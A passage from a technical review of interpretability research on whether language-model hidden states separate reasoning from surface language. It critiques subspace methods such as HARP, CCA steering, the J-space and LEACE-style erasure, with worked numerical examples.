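Wh = σ₁a₁u₁ + … + σ_d a_d u_d

where the uᵢ are orthogonal patterns of scores over the vocabulary. A direction with σᵢ = 0 cannot change any score. The reasoning subspace is the span of all such directions, and the semantic subspace is the span of the others.

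If W has full rank, this definition leaves no reasoning subspace. A singular value is zero only if some direction is orthogonal to every token's vector, which is unlikely with more than 100,000 tokens and a few thousand dimensions. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that exact zeros are rare, so they use the roughly 5% of directions with the smallest singular values. These values are markedly smaller than the rest in both models they studied, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B, but they still had to choose a cutoff. They tried subspaces of 32 to 1,024 dimensions, and 256 gave the best results on their task.

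A direction's effect on the scores depends on both σᵢ and aᵢ, so a small σᵢ doesn't guarantee a small effect. A direction with σ = 0.1 and a = 20 contributes 2 units to the scores, not much less than the 3 units from a direction with σ = 3 and a = 1. Hu and colleagues therefore checked real hidden states by deleting the reasoning component, and the tokens that the model had chosen kept their top rankings.

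The deleted component may not be reasoning. HARP takes it from the state after the last layer, which only the output matrix uses. When the model processes later tokens, its attention blocks read the states that enter each layer, not the final state. A component of the final state that has no effect on the scores therefore has no effect on the next token or any later one. It might be a trace of earlier reasoning, but the model is no longer using it. At a middle layer, the same directions could matter a great deal because later blocks can read them, but we can't tell from W what those blocks read.

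The directions do carry information about whether an answer is correct. Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network to detect wrong answers from the reasoning component alone, using four sets of factual questions. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher score from the detector than a correct one, so 50% is guessing. With Qwen on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the detector reached 92.8%, and the best earlier method 85.3%. Two controls, here on another set called NQ Open, suggest that the choice of directions matters:

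| Input to the detector | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning component | 84.0% | 89.4% |
| Randomly chosen singular directions | 67.6% | 59.5% |
| Same number of features, no projection | 62.9% | 70.4% |

However, most of these questions ask for a single fact, which a model can recall without a chain of inference, and none of the four sets tests multi-step problem solving. The detector may have learned to recognize how confident the model is.

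Hu and colleagues also removed the component while the model was running, but only for one question, about the capital of a made-up place called Epsilon. The unedited model invented a capital, Kaiyuan. With eight of the directions removed at layer 1, it answered that the capital was probably wherever the government is located. With 64 removed, it invented another city, Elea. If these directions held the reasoning, removing them should have made the answer worse. Removing eight made it better, though a single question is weak evidence.

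Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, uses a single row of the output matrix, the vector û of the token that the model currently predicts. A decomposition called PDSF splits each hidden state into four orthogonal components:

1. **P** is the projection of h onto û, scaled to length 1.
2. **D** is the projection of the rest onto the few directions along which a set of prompts differ most, which a PCA finds.
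3. **S** is the same again, from a second PCA after the removal of P and D.
4. **F** is everything that remains.

Guda describes this as an order of closeness to the prediction. But D, S and F are all at right angles to û, so they add nothing to the predicted token's score and can only change the scores of its competitors. The variance among prompts falls from D to F by construction, but the claim that D is closer to the output than F depends on further measurements.

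Guda made these in eighteen models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. On prompts that call for a one-token answer, P, D and S together had fewer than 20 effective dimensions, regardless of model width. Disturbing D changed the output immediately and often changed the framing of the task, while disturbing S changed the output only some tokens later and preserved the framing. F has little variance per dimension and is only weakly aligned with the output, but generation depended on it at every step.

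So a component can have little direct effect on the next token and still be essential. But being essential doesn't make F a reasoning part. F has thousands of dimensions and, like the remainder after language removal, contains whatever the other components do not. It probably also contains most of what all the prompts have in common, because each PCA captures only differences between prompts. A model could hardly function without all of this, whether or not the task involves reasoning. Guda accordingly uses a broader term and writes of "computation" in F.

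### What two versions of a proof have in common

Another approach is to write the same argument in two ways and look for what the hidden states share. Fang, Thai and Lei (2026), in *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, pair proofs in English with proofs in logical notation. In the English version of one proof, Tweety is a bird, all birds can fly, and therefore Tweety can fly. The logical version has bird(tweety), a formula for the rule, and can_fly(tweety). Since the two versions express the same argument in different notation, the part their hidden states share might be the logic.

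Their tool is canonical correlation analysis (CCA). It takes two sets of vectors in matched pairs and finds a direction a for the first set and a direction b for the second, such that the coordinates along a and b correlate as strongly as possible. It then repeats this for further pairs of directions, each uncorrelated with the ones before. Here is an invented example with two-dimensional states:

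| Proof | English state | Symbolic state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 1) | (10, 3) |
| 2 | (10, −1) | (−10, −3) |
| 3 | (−10, 1) | (−10, 3) |
| 4 | (−10, −1) | (10, −3) |

The first English and symbolic numbers are large but uncorrelated with each other. The second symbolic number is always three times the second English number. CCA therefore returns the second axis on both sides, with a correlation of 1. A PCA of the English states would return the first axis, which accounts for 99% of their squared length. Because CCA ignores size, it can pick out a very small part of the state.

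The perfect correlation here is not evidence of shared content. Suppose we swap the symbolic states of proofs 1 and 2. The second English numbers are still 1, −1, 1, −1, and the first symbolic numbers are now −10, 10, −10, 10. CCA flips the sign of one direction and again reports a correlation of 1. It nearly always finds a perfect correlation with four pairs of two-dimensional vectors. In general, with N pairs of vectors that have p dimensions on one side and q on the other, CCA will find a perfect correlation even in noise whenever p + q is greater than N − 1.

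Fang and colleagues had between 951 and 1,500 pairs per benchmark for fitting, while the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 dimensions. CCA on the raw states would have been meaningless. They avoid this by reducing the dimensions first:

1. At each layer, average the hidden states over the tokens of each proof, separately for the two versions.
2. Apply a PCA to each version and keep the smallest number of components that accounts for 98% of the variance.
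3. Apply CCA to the reduced vectors and keep the first 32 pairs of directions.
4. Convert the 32 English-side directions back into directions of the residual stream and make them orthonormal, which gives a basis U.

They do not report how many components step 2 leaves, so it is hard to tell how much overfitting remains. If it left 100 on each side, 1,000 pairs of pure Gaussian noise would still produce a top correlation of about 0.6. Correlations on proofs that were not used to fit CCA are a better guide. On 500 such proofs from PrOntoQA, a set of artificial problems about invented creatures, the average correlation was high in the early layers, lower in the middle ones and high again near the top, so the two versions do share something. But the model has done little computation by the early layers, so the high correlation there probably comes from simpler things than reasoning, such as the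 names that both versions contain.

Fang and colleagues then strengthen the subspace while the model writes out its reasoning. At one layer, they change the state of each generated token to

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · UUᵀh / ‖UUᵀh‖

Steering adds a vector in the direction of the state's own projection, with a length that is a fraction α of the state's length. The tested values of α ranged from 0.02 to 0.14. Accuracy rose in all 20 combinations of five models and four benchmarks, by 1.6 to 11 points. Putting three worked examples in the prompt, a more familiar technique, gave higher accuracy than steering in 11 of the 20 combinations.

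Some of the gains are uncertain. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 51.7% to 61.1% on FOLIO, which tests whether a model can judge hypotheses from premises, but the test had only 203 problems. Fang and colleagues chose the layer and the strength by searching up to 56 combinations on 50 development problems.

In control tests on PrOntoQA with the same model, random directions gave no consistent improvement, and pushing the state the opposite way sharply reduced accuracy. A subspace fitted on PrOntoQA also raised accuracy from 48.8% to 51.8% on the multiple-choice version of LogiQA 2.0, which is based on civil service examinations. On a test of common sense, accuracy barely changed, from 65.2% to 65.0%. The subspace therefore seems to contain something useful for logic problems.

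It is much less clear whether that something is logic. Both versions of a proof share a topic (Tweety, birds and flying in the Tweety proof), have similar lengths, and end with the same English sentence, which correctly states whether the claim is true. When Fang and colleagues measured which words lay most strongly in the subspace, names and invented concepts such as "wumpus" scored highest. Negations and quantifiers such as "every" scored lower, though still clearly above zero. This is expected if the subspace mostly holds the topic of the proof. The remainder after language removal was a poor definition of reasoning partly because it also contained the topic.

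Better comparisons would be fairly easy to make. Matching each English proof with the symbolic proof of a different problem would show how much correlation CCA produces by overfitting, but Fang and colleagues report no such test. Comparing proofs that have the same names but different arguments, or the same argument with different names, would separate logic from topic. Random directions are also a weak baseline for steering, because a random 32-dimensional subspace contains on average less than 1% of the squared length of a 4,096-dimensional state. A fairer baseline would be the 32 directions along which English proofs vary most.

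Some of the gains might also come from breaking repetitive loops, since a response with no answer after 1,024 tokens counts as wrong. On PrOntoQA, steering shortened the responses that had been wrong by almost ten steps on average. In one example, the unsteered model kept repeating that it could not conclude anything.

### The J-space

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) defines its directions by the words that a model could say. Their idea is that a model may need a word as an intermediate step without ever writing it. For example, to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it has to work out that the animal is a spider, but the answer is "8".

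To find a direction for "spider", they ask how a small change in a hidden state would affect the model's later states. For layer ℓ and position t, they compute the derivative of every number in the final-layer state with respect to every number in the current one, at position t and all positions after it. Such a table of derivatives is called a Jacobian. They average it over positions and over 1,000 passages of text, which gives one d × d matrix per layer:

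J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

The J-lens vectors are the rows of the matrix product WJ(ℓ), where W is the output matrix, with one row per vocabulary token. On average, a small push along the "spider" vector makes the model more likely to say "spider" now or later. Averaging over many passages matters because an estimate from a single passage would also reflect how the model happened to be using the concept there. The logit lens that Wendler and colleagues used is the special case in which J(ℓ) is the identity matrix.

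Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of all sums of at most k J-lens vectors with non-negative weights, where k is usually no more than 25. They limit the number of vectors because only about 25 are strongly active at a time. The span of all the J-lens vectors can't single out a reasoning part, because they outnumber the residual stream's dimensions and typically span all of it.

This set isn't a subspace. For example, with k = 1 and the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), the J-space consists of three rays from the origin. It contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not their sum, (1, 1). Such a set therefore has no basis U and no orthogonal complement. The J-space component of a hidden state is instead the nearest point in the set, which an algorithm approximates by adding one vector at a time. This component accounts for at most 10% of the variance in hidden states.

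Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses these directions by swapping a state's coordinates along two of them. Swapping the coordinates for "spider" and "ant" changed the model's answer from "8" to "6". On 50 questions that require one unspoken intermediate step, such swaps produced the matching new answer in 70% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

In a further experiment, researchers compared the J-space with the rest of the state. For each intermediate step, such as "China", they averaged the state over prompts that imply China in different ways, then subtracted the average over all the intermediate concepts. They split the resulting vector into its J-space component, typically 10–15% of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping only the J-space components between concepts changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainders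 did so in 28%, although they contain most of the variance. That figure fell to 6% when the researchers also held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values. This is stronger evidence than a comparison with random directions, because both parts come from a representation of the same concept.

When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at later layers. But exchanging number words in other prompts often failed. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the vectors for number words do not match the model's representation of them. Both possibilities limit what the J-space can reveal about mathematics problems.

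### Suppressing the J-space

The suppression experiment tests reasoning more broadly. At every token, over a range of layers, Gurnee and colleagues removed the state's projection onto each of the ten most active J-lens vectors. To avoid deleting the answer itself, they made an exception for vectors whose tokens were among the ten most probable next tokens in the unedited run. The version that covered the widest range of layers reduced accuracy on the two-step questions from near 100% to near zero. On ordinary text, most next-token predictions changed much less, and the text remained fluent.

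Sonnet 4.5 was then tested on fourteen tasks. Even the heaviest suppression hardly affected its scores on multiple-choice exam questions, sentiment classification, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, finding the odd one out, or extracting an answer from a passage. But suppression lowered its scores well below those of unedited Haiku 4.5 on two-step questions, analogies, a simple cipher, trivia, summaries, translation and sonnets.

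Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a difference between automatic and flexible processing. But the tasks also differ in what the model had to output. It could choose from given options or copy from a given text in every task it still did well, whereas it had to produce something itself in every task where performance collapsed. Performance fell on trivia questions but not on exam questions, even though trivia needs no more inference than many exam questions do. The design also partly explains why the model stayed fluent, because the experiment left the vectors of the most probable next tokens intact. These usually included the vector for the correct answer, which makes the failures on two-step questions more convincing.

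On GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics benchmark that is the English source of the MGSM problems, suppression did much less harm when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer immediately. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing a step down removes the need to hold it in the J-space. If so, a hidden state contains only part of the reasoning in a written-out solution, and the rest is in the text the model has already written. This matters for separating reasoning from language in such solutions, because the earlier steps are written in some language.

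The J-space also contains some surface language, because its directions correspond to tokens, which usually belong to a particular language. When the model had to give the opposite of the Chinese word for "small", the J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger", and also the word "Chinese". Replacing "big" and "bigger" with "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". In this example, an intermediate step in English led to an answer in Chinese, and the J-space also held a label for the output language. The harm to translation also suggests that the J-space contains information about language, though translation requires understanding the content too.

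The experiment most relevant to separating reasoning from language used eight short passages whose language was obvious but never named. One passage was in Spanish, and Gurnee and colleagues swapped the vectors for "Spanish" and "French" while the model read the question that followed. When asked which language the passage was in, the model now answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. The word "Spanish" was active in the J-space in all these tasks but affected only some of the answers.

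The model therefore seems to represent the language of a text in at least two ways, one for answering questions about the language and another for writing in it. This is evidence for separate use, although from few passages. It is also a reason to be careful with language subspaces estimated from averages, since the average difference between Spanish and French states could include both representations. The experiment tests independence in only one direction. Changing the word "Spanish" left the Spanish writing intact, but Gurnee and colleagues did not try removing whatever produces the Spanish writing to check whether the model still makes the inferences.

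## Orthogonality and the choice of projection

If the language subspace is orthogonal to whatever carries the reasoning, the orthogonal projection h − UUᵀh removes the language and leaves the reasoning unchanged. But much of the orthogonality described above comes from the method, not the model. MEAN-SVD's anchor and language subspace, the two subspaces in *HARP*, and Guda's four components are all orthogonal by construction.

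To measure orthogonality, a researcher has to estimate the two subspaces separately, without any step that makes one perpendicular to the other, and then compute the angles between them.

### Principal angles and overlap

Two subspaces form several angles, called principal angles, with one for each dimension of the smaller subspace. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to the vectors that form the earlier angles. If the columns of U and V are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values σᵢ of UᵀV.

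The average of the σᵢ² summarizes these angles in one number, the overlap. It is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if the larger one contains the smaller. For example, the floor and a wall of a room are planes that share a line, so one of their principal angles is 0°. The other is 90°, so their overlap is 0.5, although most people would call them perpendicular.

Whether an overlap is high depends on the overlap expected by chance. Two random subspaces of ranks r and s in d dimensions have an average overlap of max(r, s)/d. For two planes in three dimensions this is 2/3, so the floor and the wall overlap less than two random planes do on average.

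Two random directions in a hidden state are usually nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two random unit vectors averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. For the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen-2.5-7B this is about 0.017, which puts 95% of random pairs between 88 and 92 degrees. Two random ten-dimensional subspaces have an average overlap of 0.28%, and even their smallest principal angle, the smallest angle between any vector in one and any vector in the other, is typically about 85 degrees. So if a language direction is nearly perpendicular to a reasoning direction, that doesn't show that training pushed them apart, because we would expect the same of two unrelated directions.

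Real hidden states are not spread evenly over all directions, however, and this raises the chance level. Two subspaces estimated from real states can overlap simply because both include the directions of greatest variance. A fairer comparison uses random vectors with the same covariance matrix Σ as the hidden states. Their cosines have a standard deviation of roughly

√tr(Σ²) / tr(Σ)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Suppose that ten of the 3,584 directions have a standard deviation ten times that of the others. The formula then gives 0.070 instead of 0.017. Evidence that a model keeps language and reasoning apart would be an overlap clearly below this matched level, and a comparison with uniformly random directions can't provide it.

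### A right angle taken as an assumption

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, start from orthogonality and check it afterwards. They want to show that the length of a hidden state indicates how intensively a model is reasoning. To do so, they compare responses with a written chain of thought to responses without one, and write the two average states as

h(think) = h(base) + h(reasoning)

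h(non-think) = h(base) + a small error

They assume that the base and reasoning components are nearly perpendicular, and call this a "modeling prior". They justify it partly with the brain-imaging research by Amalric and Dehaene that Zhao and colleagues also cite. The assumption matters because the squared length of a sum is the sum of the squared lengths plus twice the dot product. The extra length of h(think) measures the reasoning component only if the dot product is small.

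The paper's appendix reports a cosine of 0.057 between the two components, averaged over the last quarter of the layers in Qwen3-4B and Llama3-8B. At layer 5, the cosine was 0.314, an angle of 72 degrees. The appendix gives no chance level for either figure. The cosine between two random vectors with the 4,096 dimensions of Llama3-8B would have a standard deviation of 0.016, so 0.057 is small but larger than chance would make it.

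It also isn't negligible for their purpose. The base component had a length of about 186 and the reasoning component about 117, so twice the dot product is roughly 2,500, or 18% of the reasoning component's squared length. With the same lengths and the cosine from layer 5, twice the dot product would be as large as that squared length.

The two components aren't independent estimates. If h(base) is essentially the average state without a chain of thought, then h(reasoning) is h(think) minus that same vector. The dot product of h(base) and h(reasoning) is then zero whenever the projection of h(think) onto h(base) equals h(base). A dot product near zero therefore means that a chain of thought hardly changes the state's component along h(base). This is little evidence about surface language, because h(base) includes everything that responses with and without a chain of thought share, such as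 the topic, the problem and the language of the text.

### A space where the two parts are orthogonal, and trained models where they are not

A model could in principle keep language and content at right angles at almost no cost. Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, prove this by constructing such a space. They give each concept c a unit vector z(c) and each language ℓ a vector u(ℓ) of length ρ in a separate set of dimensions. The vector for a concept in a language is the two placed end to end and rescaled to length 1:

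x(c, ℓ) = [z(c), u(ℓ)] / √(1 + ρ²)

This is the additive model with no interaction, and with the two effects at right angles. The cosine between two such vectors is

[z(c)·z(c′) + u(ℓ)·u(ℓ′)] / (1 + ρ²)

Within one language, the second dot product is always ρ², so the concepts keep the same order of similarity in every language. Bafna and colleagues also require each concept to be closer to its translations than to any other concept in any language. If ρ = 1 and no two concept vectors have a cosine above 0.9, this requirement is met when every pair of language vectors has a cosine above 0.9. Translations then have a cosine above 0.95, and different concepts have a cosine of at most 0.95.

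The language vectors therefore only have to be distinguishable, not perpendicular to one another. The number of distinguishable points on a sphere grows exponentially with its dimension, so the number of dimensions needed for L languages grows only as log L. Bafna and colleagues show that 30 extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages. They give all the language vectors one large shared coordinate and choose the other 29 at random. The probability that at least one pair of vectors ends up too close is at most 0.82. Since that is less than 1, an arrangement without such a pair must exist.

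The proof shows that separation is cheap, but not that training produces it. To see what training does, Bafna and colleagues trained small encoders with four layers on up to 100 languages. They measured the language subspace from the differences between translations, and the concept subspace from the differences between texts in the same language. For each, they kept the smallest set of directions that accounted for 20% of the squared length, with ranks d(l) and d(c), and corrected the overlap for chance:

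O = (average σᵢ² − max(d(c), d(l))/d) / (1 − max(d(c), d(l))/d)

A value of 0 means chance-level overlap and 1 means complete overlap. They plot the results and describe the overlap as "generally high" for all training settings and numbers of languages. The language subspace was also not compact. Its effective dimension rose with the number of languages, reaching as much as 50% of the available dimensions in the only setting they examined for this.

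That percentage depends heavily on how one counts dimensions. Bafna and colleagues divide the squared sum of the singular values by the sum of their squares. The more common version, the participation ratio, replaces each singular value in this formula with its square, which gives much less weight to small ones. With one singular value of 10 and 99 of 1, their formula gives about 60 dimensions and the common one about 4. The differences they compute between translations also include the interaction and noise, which raise the count further.

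The high overlap is harder to dismiss, but the chance correction assumes that all directions are equally likely. If a few directions dominate the differences between texts of any kind, both subspaces will contain them. Bafna and colleagues also describe the experiment as preliminary, and it used a four-layer encoder that doesn't solve mathematics problems. Still, the two subspaces were estimated from different comparisons, and they overlapped strongly instead of being orthogonal.

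### Which inner product?

All these angles depend on the ordinary dot product, and we could choose a different inner product. Any two subspaces with no direction in common are orthogonal under some inner product. To construct one, we can combine bases of the two subspaces, extend them to a basis of the whole space, and take the dot product in the resulting coordinates. The two subspaces are then orthogonal because they lie along different axes.

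*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that a claim about representations should specify which changes of coordinates leave it true. Any invertible linear change preserves the dimension of a subspace and whether two subspaces intersect beyond the origin, but only rotations, reflections, uniform rescaling and their combinations preserve all angles.

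This is a problem for the non-overlap claim. Whether two subspaces share a direction doesn't depend on the coordinates, but they almost never do. For example, a random ten-dimensional subspace and a random 1,000-dimensional one in a 3,584-dimensional space share none. The angles between them are more informative, but they depend on the coordinates.

The choice of coordinates can also affect the estimate of the language subspace. Yao and colleagues point out that a difference between means requires no inner product, whereas PCA needs one to rank directions by variance. At full rank, MEAN-SVD finds the same subspace in any coordinates, because that subspace is the span of the differences between the language means. At lower ranks the result depends on the coordinates, as DIFFPCA's generally does. Comparing a classifier's weights with a difference of means is also risky. If a change of coordinates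 multiplies states by a matrix A, a difference v becomes Av, but a weight vector w must become the inverse transpose of A times w to give the same scores. This preserves their dot product but can change the angle between them.

One proposal for a better inner product comes from Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other. Language and gender are an example, since "king", "queen", *roi* and *reine* cover all four combinations of English or French with male or female. Their causal inner product is meant to make such concepts orthogonal. *When Language Representations Interact* computes it from the covariance Σ(γ) of the vectors in the output matrix, one per vocabulary token:

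⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Σ(γ)⁻¹ y

This inner product is the ordinary dot product after whitening, a change of coordinates that gives the token vectors the same variance in every direction. The covariance formula doesn't use any information about which concepts are separable, so a particular pair of separable concepts may not be orthogonal under it. Finding that they are orthogonal can therefore count as evidence, because the definition alone doesn't guarantee it.

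One might want another inner product because the output step doesn't determine one. A token's score is the dot product of the state and the token's vector. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that multiplying the token vectors by any invertible matrix and the states by its inverse transpose leaves every probability the same, even though this can change the angles. Yao and colleagues show a similar freedom inside attention blocks, where the function the model computes doesn't determine the angles between queries or between keys.

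Normalization in models such as Llama-2 restricts this freedom in the residual stream, because it divides each state by its length, up to a constant. The learned weights that follow the division aren't an obstacle, since one can merge them into the next matrix. But multiplying every state by a matrix that stretches some directions more than others would change the length by a different factor for each state, and no fixed adjustment to the later weights could undo that. Rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling don't cause this problem. They are exactly the changes that preserve angles, so angles in the residual stream of such a model have a definite value.

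This gives the ordinary inner product a special status, but a limited one, because the blocks can still combine perpendicular directions.

### Removing language when the parts are not at right angles

Suppose content lies along c = (1, 0) and language along g = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their cosine is 0.6. A state with two units of content and three of language is

h = 2c + 3g = (3.8, 2.4)

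The dot product g·h is 4.2, so orthogonal projection subtracts 4.2g and leaves (1.28, −0.96). The content was (2, 0), so its squared length falls from 4 to 2.56, a loss of 36%. This fraction is the square of the cosine between g and the content, and it doesn't depend on how much language the state contained.

An oblique projection can avoid this loss. It also subtracts a multiple of g, but measures the amount with a vector w that is perpendicular to c:

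h′ = h − g (w·h)/(w·g)

With w = (0, 1), the amount is 2.4/0.8 = 3, and the result is (2, 0). This projection is orthogonal in coordinates whose axes are c and g.

The 36% loss can be misleading, though. Both methods subtract a multiple of g, so their results differ only by a multiple of g, here 1.2g. Suppose a later block reads content with the weights (1, −0.75), which give 1 for c and 0 for g. It gets 2 from the original state and 2 after either projection. A block that reads the first coordinate gets 3.8 from the original state, 1.28 after orthogonal projection and 2 after oblique projection. Orthogonal projection therefore harms only the parts of the model that language was already affecting. Whether a real model has many such parts has to be measured, because it can't be worked out from the angle between c and g.

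### Four removal operators

The oblique projection in this example requires us to know c, and there is no agreed way to find the reasoning part of a real hidden state. Some operators use the covariance of the data instead. Punglia and colleagues write their edits in the common form h′ = h − λδ(h), where λ is the strength and δ is one of several operators:

| Operator | δ(h) |
|---|---|
| Orthogonal projection | UUᵀh |
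| LEACE | Σ^(1/2) QQᵀ Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ) |
| Wiener-style shrinkage | Σ(g) [Σ(g) + Σ(c) + Σ(ε)]⁻¹ (h − μ) |

The same comparison should include a mean-preserving projection, UUᵀ(h − μ). The average state is μ, the covariance of all states is Σ, and Q is an orthonormal basis of the language subspace after whitening. Σ(g), Σ(c) and Σ(ε) are the covariances of the language effect, the problem effect and the remainder.

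To compare the operators, we can add some statistics to the example. Suppose the data contain two equally common languages, one with a language coefficient of 1 and the other with 3. The content coefficient has a mean and variance of 1 in both, and each coordinate also has noise with a variance of 0.4. The average state is then μ = c + 2g, and h = 2c + 3g comes from the second language. Ideally, removal would keep the two units of content and replace the language coefficient with its average, giving 2c + 2g. At full strength, the operators give:

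| Operator | Multiple of g subtracted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal projection | 4.20 | 2c − 1.20g |
| Mean-preserving projection | 1.60 | 2c + 1.40g |
| LEACE | 1.23 | 2c + 1.77g |
| Wiener-style shrinkage | 0.80 | 2c + 2.20g |

All four operators move the state only along g. In higher dimensions, when they use the full-rank subspace spanned by the language means, they leave every component perpendicular to that subspace unchanged. They differ only in how they change the component within it.

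Orthogonal projection takes the language coefficient to −1.2, far from the values of 1 and 3 in the data, because it also deletes the part of the average state that lies in the subspace. This deletion shifts all states by the same vector, so it preserves the differences between them. But it can still change the output, since later blocks aren't linear and may respond poorly to states unlike any from training. Orthogonal projection therefore both removes the differences between languages and shifts the average, while mean-preserving projection only removes the differences between languages.

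Mean-preserving projection still subtracts too much here, because it treats all variation along g as language, including variation that comes from content. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) corrects for much of this. It first whitens the states, which makes content and language perpendicular in this example if there is no noise. It then projects out the language direction and reverses the whitening. Without noise, it would subtract exactly 1 and return the ideal 2c + 2g, even though the direction of c is not an input. As the noise grows, its result approaches that of mean-preserving projection.

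Wiener-style shrinkage, named after a filter in signal processing, estimates how much of the state's deviation from the mean is due to language and subtracts only that estimate. In one dimension, if language accounts for a variance of 9 and everything else for 1, it removes 90% of the deviation. With the variances reversed, it removes 10%. This protects directions in which problems differ more than languages do, but it leaves some of the language in place. In the example, 35% of the difference between the two languages remains.

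### What LEACE guarantees

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) derives its operator from a theorem about linear classifiers. The paper calls a representation linearly guarded if no linear classifier can use it to achieve a lower expected loss than the best classifier that ignores its input. The theorem shows that this holds if and only if all classes have the same mean vector. It covers every loss that is convex in the classifier's output, including the cross-entropy used in logistic regression.

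With a convex loss, a classifier's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class mean. If all the class means coincide, the classifier can therefore do no better than one that always gives the output it gives at that shared mean. Conversely, if two means differ, a classifier that always gives the same output can reduce its cross-entropy loss by giving a little weight to the difference between them.

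It follows that any linear edit works if it reduces the differences between class means to zero. LEACE is the edit of this kind with the smallest average squared change to the states. Orthogonal projection also works if the subspace contains all the differences, but it can change the states more than guardedness requires, because it makes them orthogonal to the whole subspace. Earlier researchers favoured it because it moves each state to the nearest point that is orthogonal to the subspace.

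Belrose and colleagues also prove that the same edit is the smallest under every inner product. If we changed coordinates, fit LEACE there and changed back, we would get the same edit. So the least disruptive way to equalize the language means does not depend on the inner product, even though the angle between language and reasoning does.

The guarantee holds only at full strength. At λ = 0.3, Punglia and colleagues' reference strength for the middle layers, the differences between the means shrink by only 30%, and a retrained classifier can still use them. The guarantee also requires the subspace to contain all the differences between the means, so it doesn't apply to LEACE-style removal of a DIFFPCA subspace, as Punglia and colleagues note.

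The guarantee also applies only to the data used for fitting, which helps explain why classifiers could still identify the language after Punglia and colleagues projected out a MEAN-SVD subspace. At rank ten, that subspace contains all the differences among the eleven language means on MATH, so the theorem implies that a logistic regression trained on those same MATH states could have done no better than guessing. They trained and tested theirs on MGSM, where the language means evidently differ in other directions as well. Their result therefore shows that a language subspace fitted on one corpus does not contain all the language information in another, which is somewhat different from showing that it misses language information in the corpus it was fitted on.

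A linear score can distinguish two languages quite well even when its mean is the same in both. Suppose nine out of ten states in one language score −1 and the tenth scores 9, while in the other language nine score 1 and the tenth scores −9. Both means are 0, so logistic regression would learn nothing from this score. But classifying states by the sign of the score identifies the language 90% of the time. The theorem doesn't exclude this because it covers only convex losses, and classification error is not convex. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, which depends on the ranking of the scores. A nonlinear classifier can also use other differences between the languages, such as a difference in spread, and the later blocks of a language model are nonlinear.

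Finally, equal means can be the wrong goal. If the average English state contains more of a correct solution than the average Swahili state, LEACE also removes that difference. SPLINCE, a later operator that *Erasing the Wrong Thing* analyses, equalizes the means too but preserves the covariance between the states and a second label. If that label recorded whether the model's answer was correct, SPLINCE would keep the states' linear relationship with correctness. But it would protect only this relationship, and a right-or-wrong label captures very little of how a model solves a problem.

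## Measuring what a subspace captures and what its removal leaves

All four operators can remove any subspace, including one that has little to do with language. MEAN-SVD returns ten directions for almost any eleven mean vectors, so getting ten directions doesn't show that they capture language. Researchers can check a subspace by measuring how much of the difference between translations lies inside it, and how well a classifier can recognize the language after its removal.

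### Capture

For problem i in languages s and t, the translation difference is v = h(i, t) − h(i, s). Punglia and colleagues define the capture of v by a subspace with orthonormal basis U as

ρ(v) = ‖Uᵀv‖² / ‖v‖²

Capture is 1 if the difference v lies inside the subspace U and 0 if v is at right angles to it. It is averaged over all evaluation problems and all 55 pairs of languages, with equal weight for each difference regardless of its length. For example, if the differences are (10, 0) and (0, 1) and U is the first axis, the captures are 1 and 0, which average to 50%. Dividing the total squared length inside the subspace by the total squared length would give 99%, because the first difference is much longer.

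Capture is also a check on the additive model. At rank ten, MEAN-SVD's subspace contains the whole language effect, so if the evaluation problems resemble the fitting problems, anything outside that subspace must be interaction or noise.

### What a subspace has to beat

A random subspace of rank r captures, on average, r/d of any vector's squared length, because each of the d directions in a random basis has the same expected share. For Qwen2.5-7B, with d = 3,584, that is 0.28% at rank 10 and 2.8% at rank 100. The values Punglia and colleagues measured agree with this.

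A random subspace is too weak a baseline, because hidden states vary far more along some directions than others. Suppose again that ten of the 3,584 directions have a standard deviation ten times that of the rest. Those ten then account for 22% of the variance, so a subspace made of them would capture about 22% of the squared difference between any two unrelated states, such as those of two English problems. That is nearly 80 times what a random subspace of the same size would capture, even though the ten directions contain nothing specific to language.

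The top principal components of the states, fitted without language labels, are a harder baseline to beat. Punglia and colleagues call this version ACTIVATION-PCA. But these components also carry information about language. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) plotted vectors of German and French summaries of Swiss court decisions, and the first principal component alone separated the two languages almost perfectly. So if a language subspace only matches ACTIVATION-PCA, it may contain just the dominant directions, or those directions may themselves be about language. Principal components fitted only to the English states would help distinguish these cases, because they can't reflect differences between languages.

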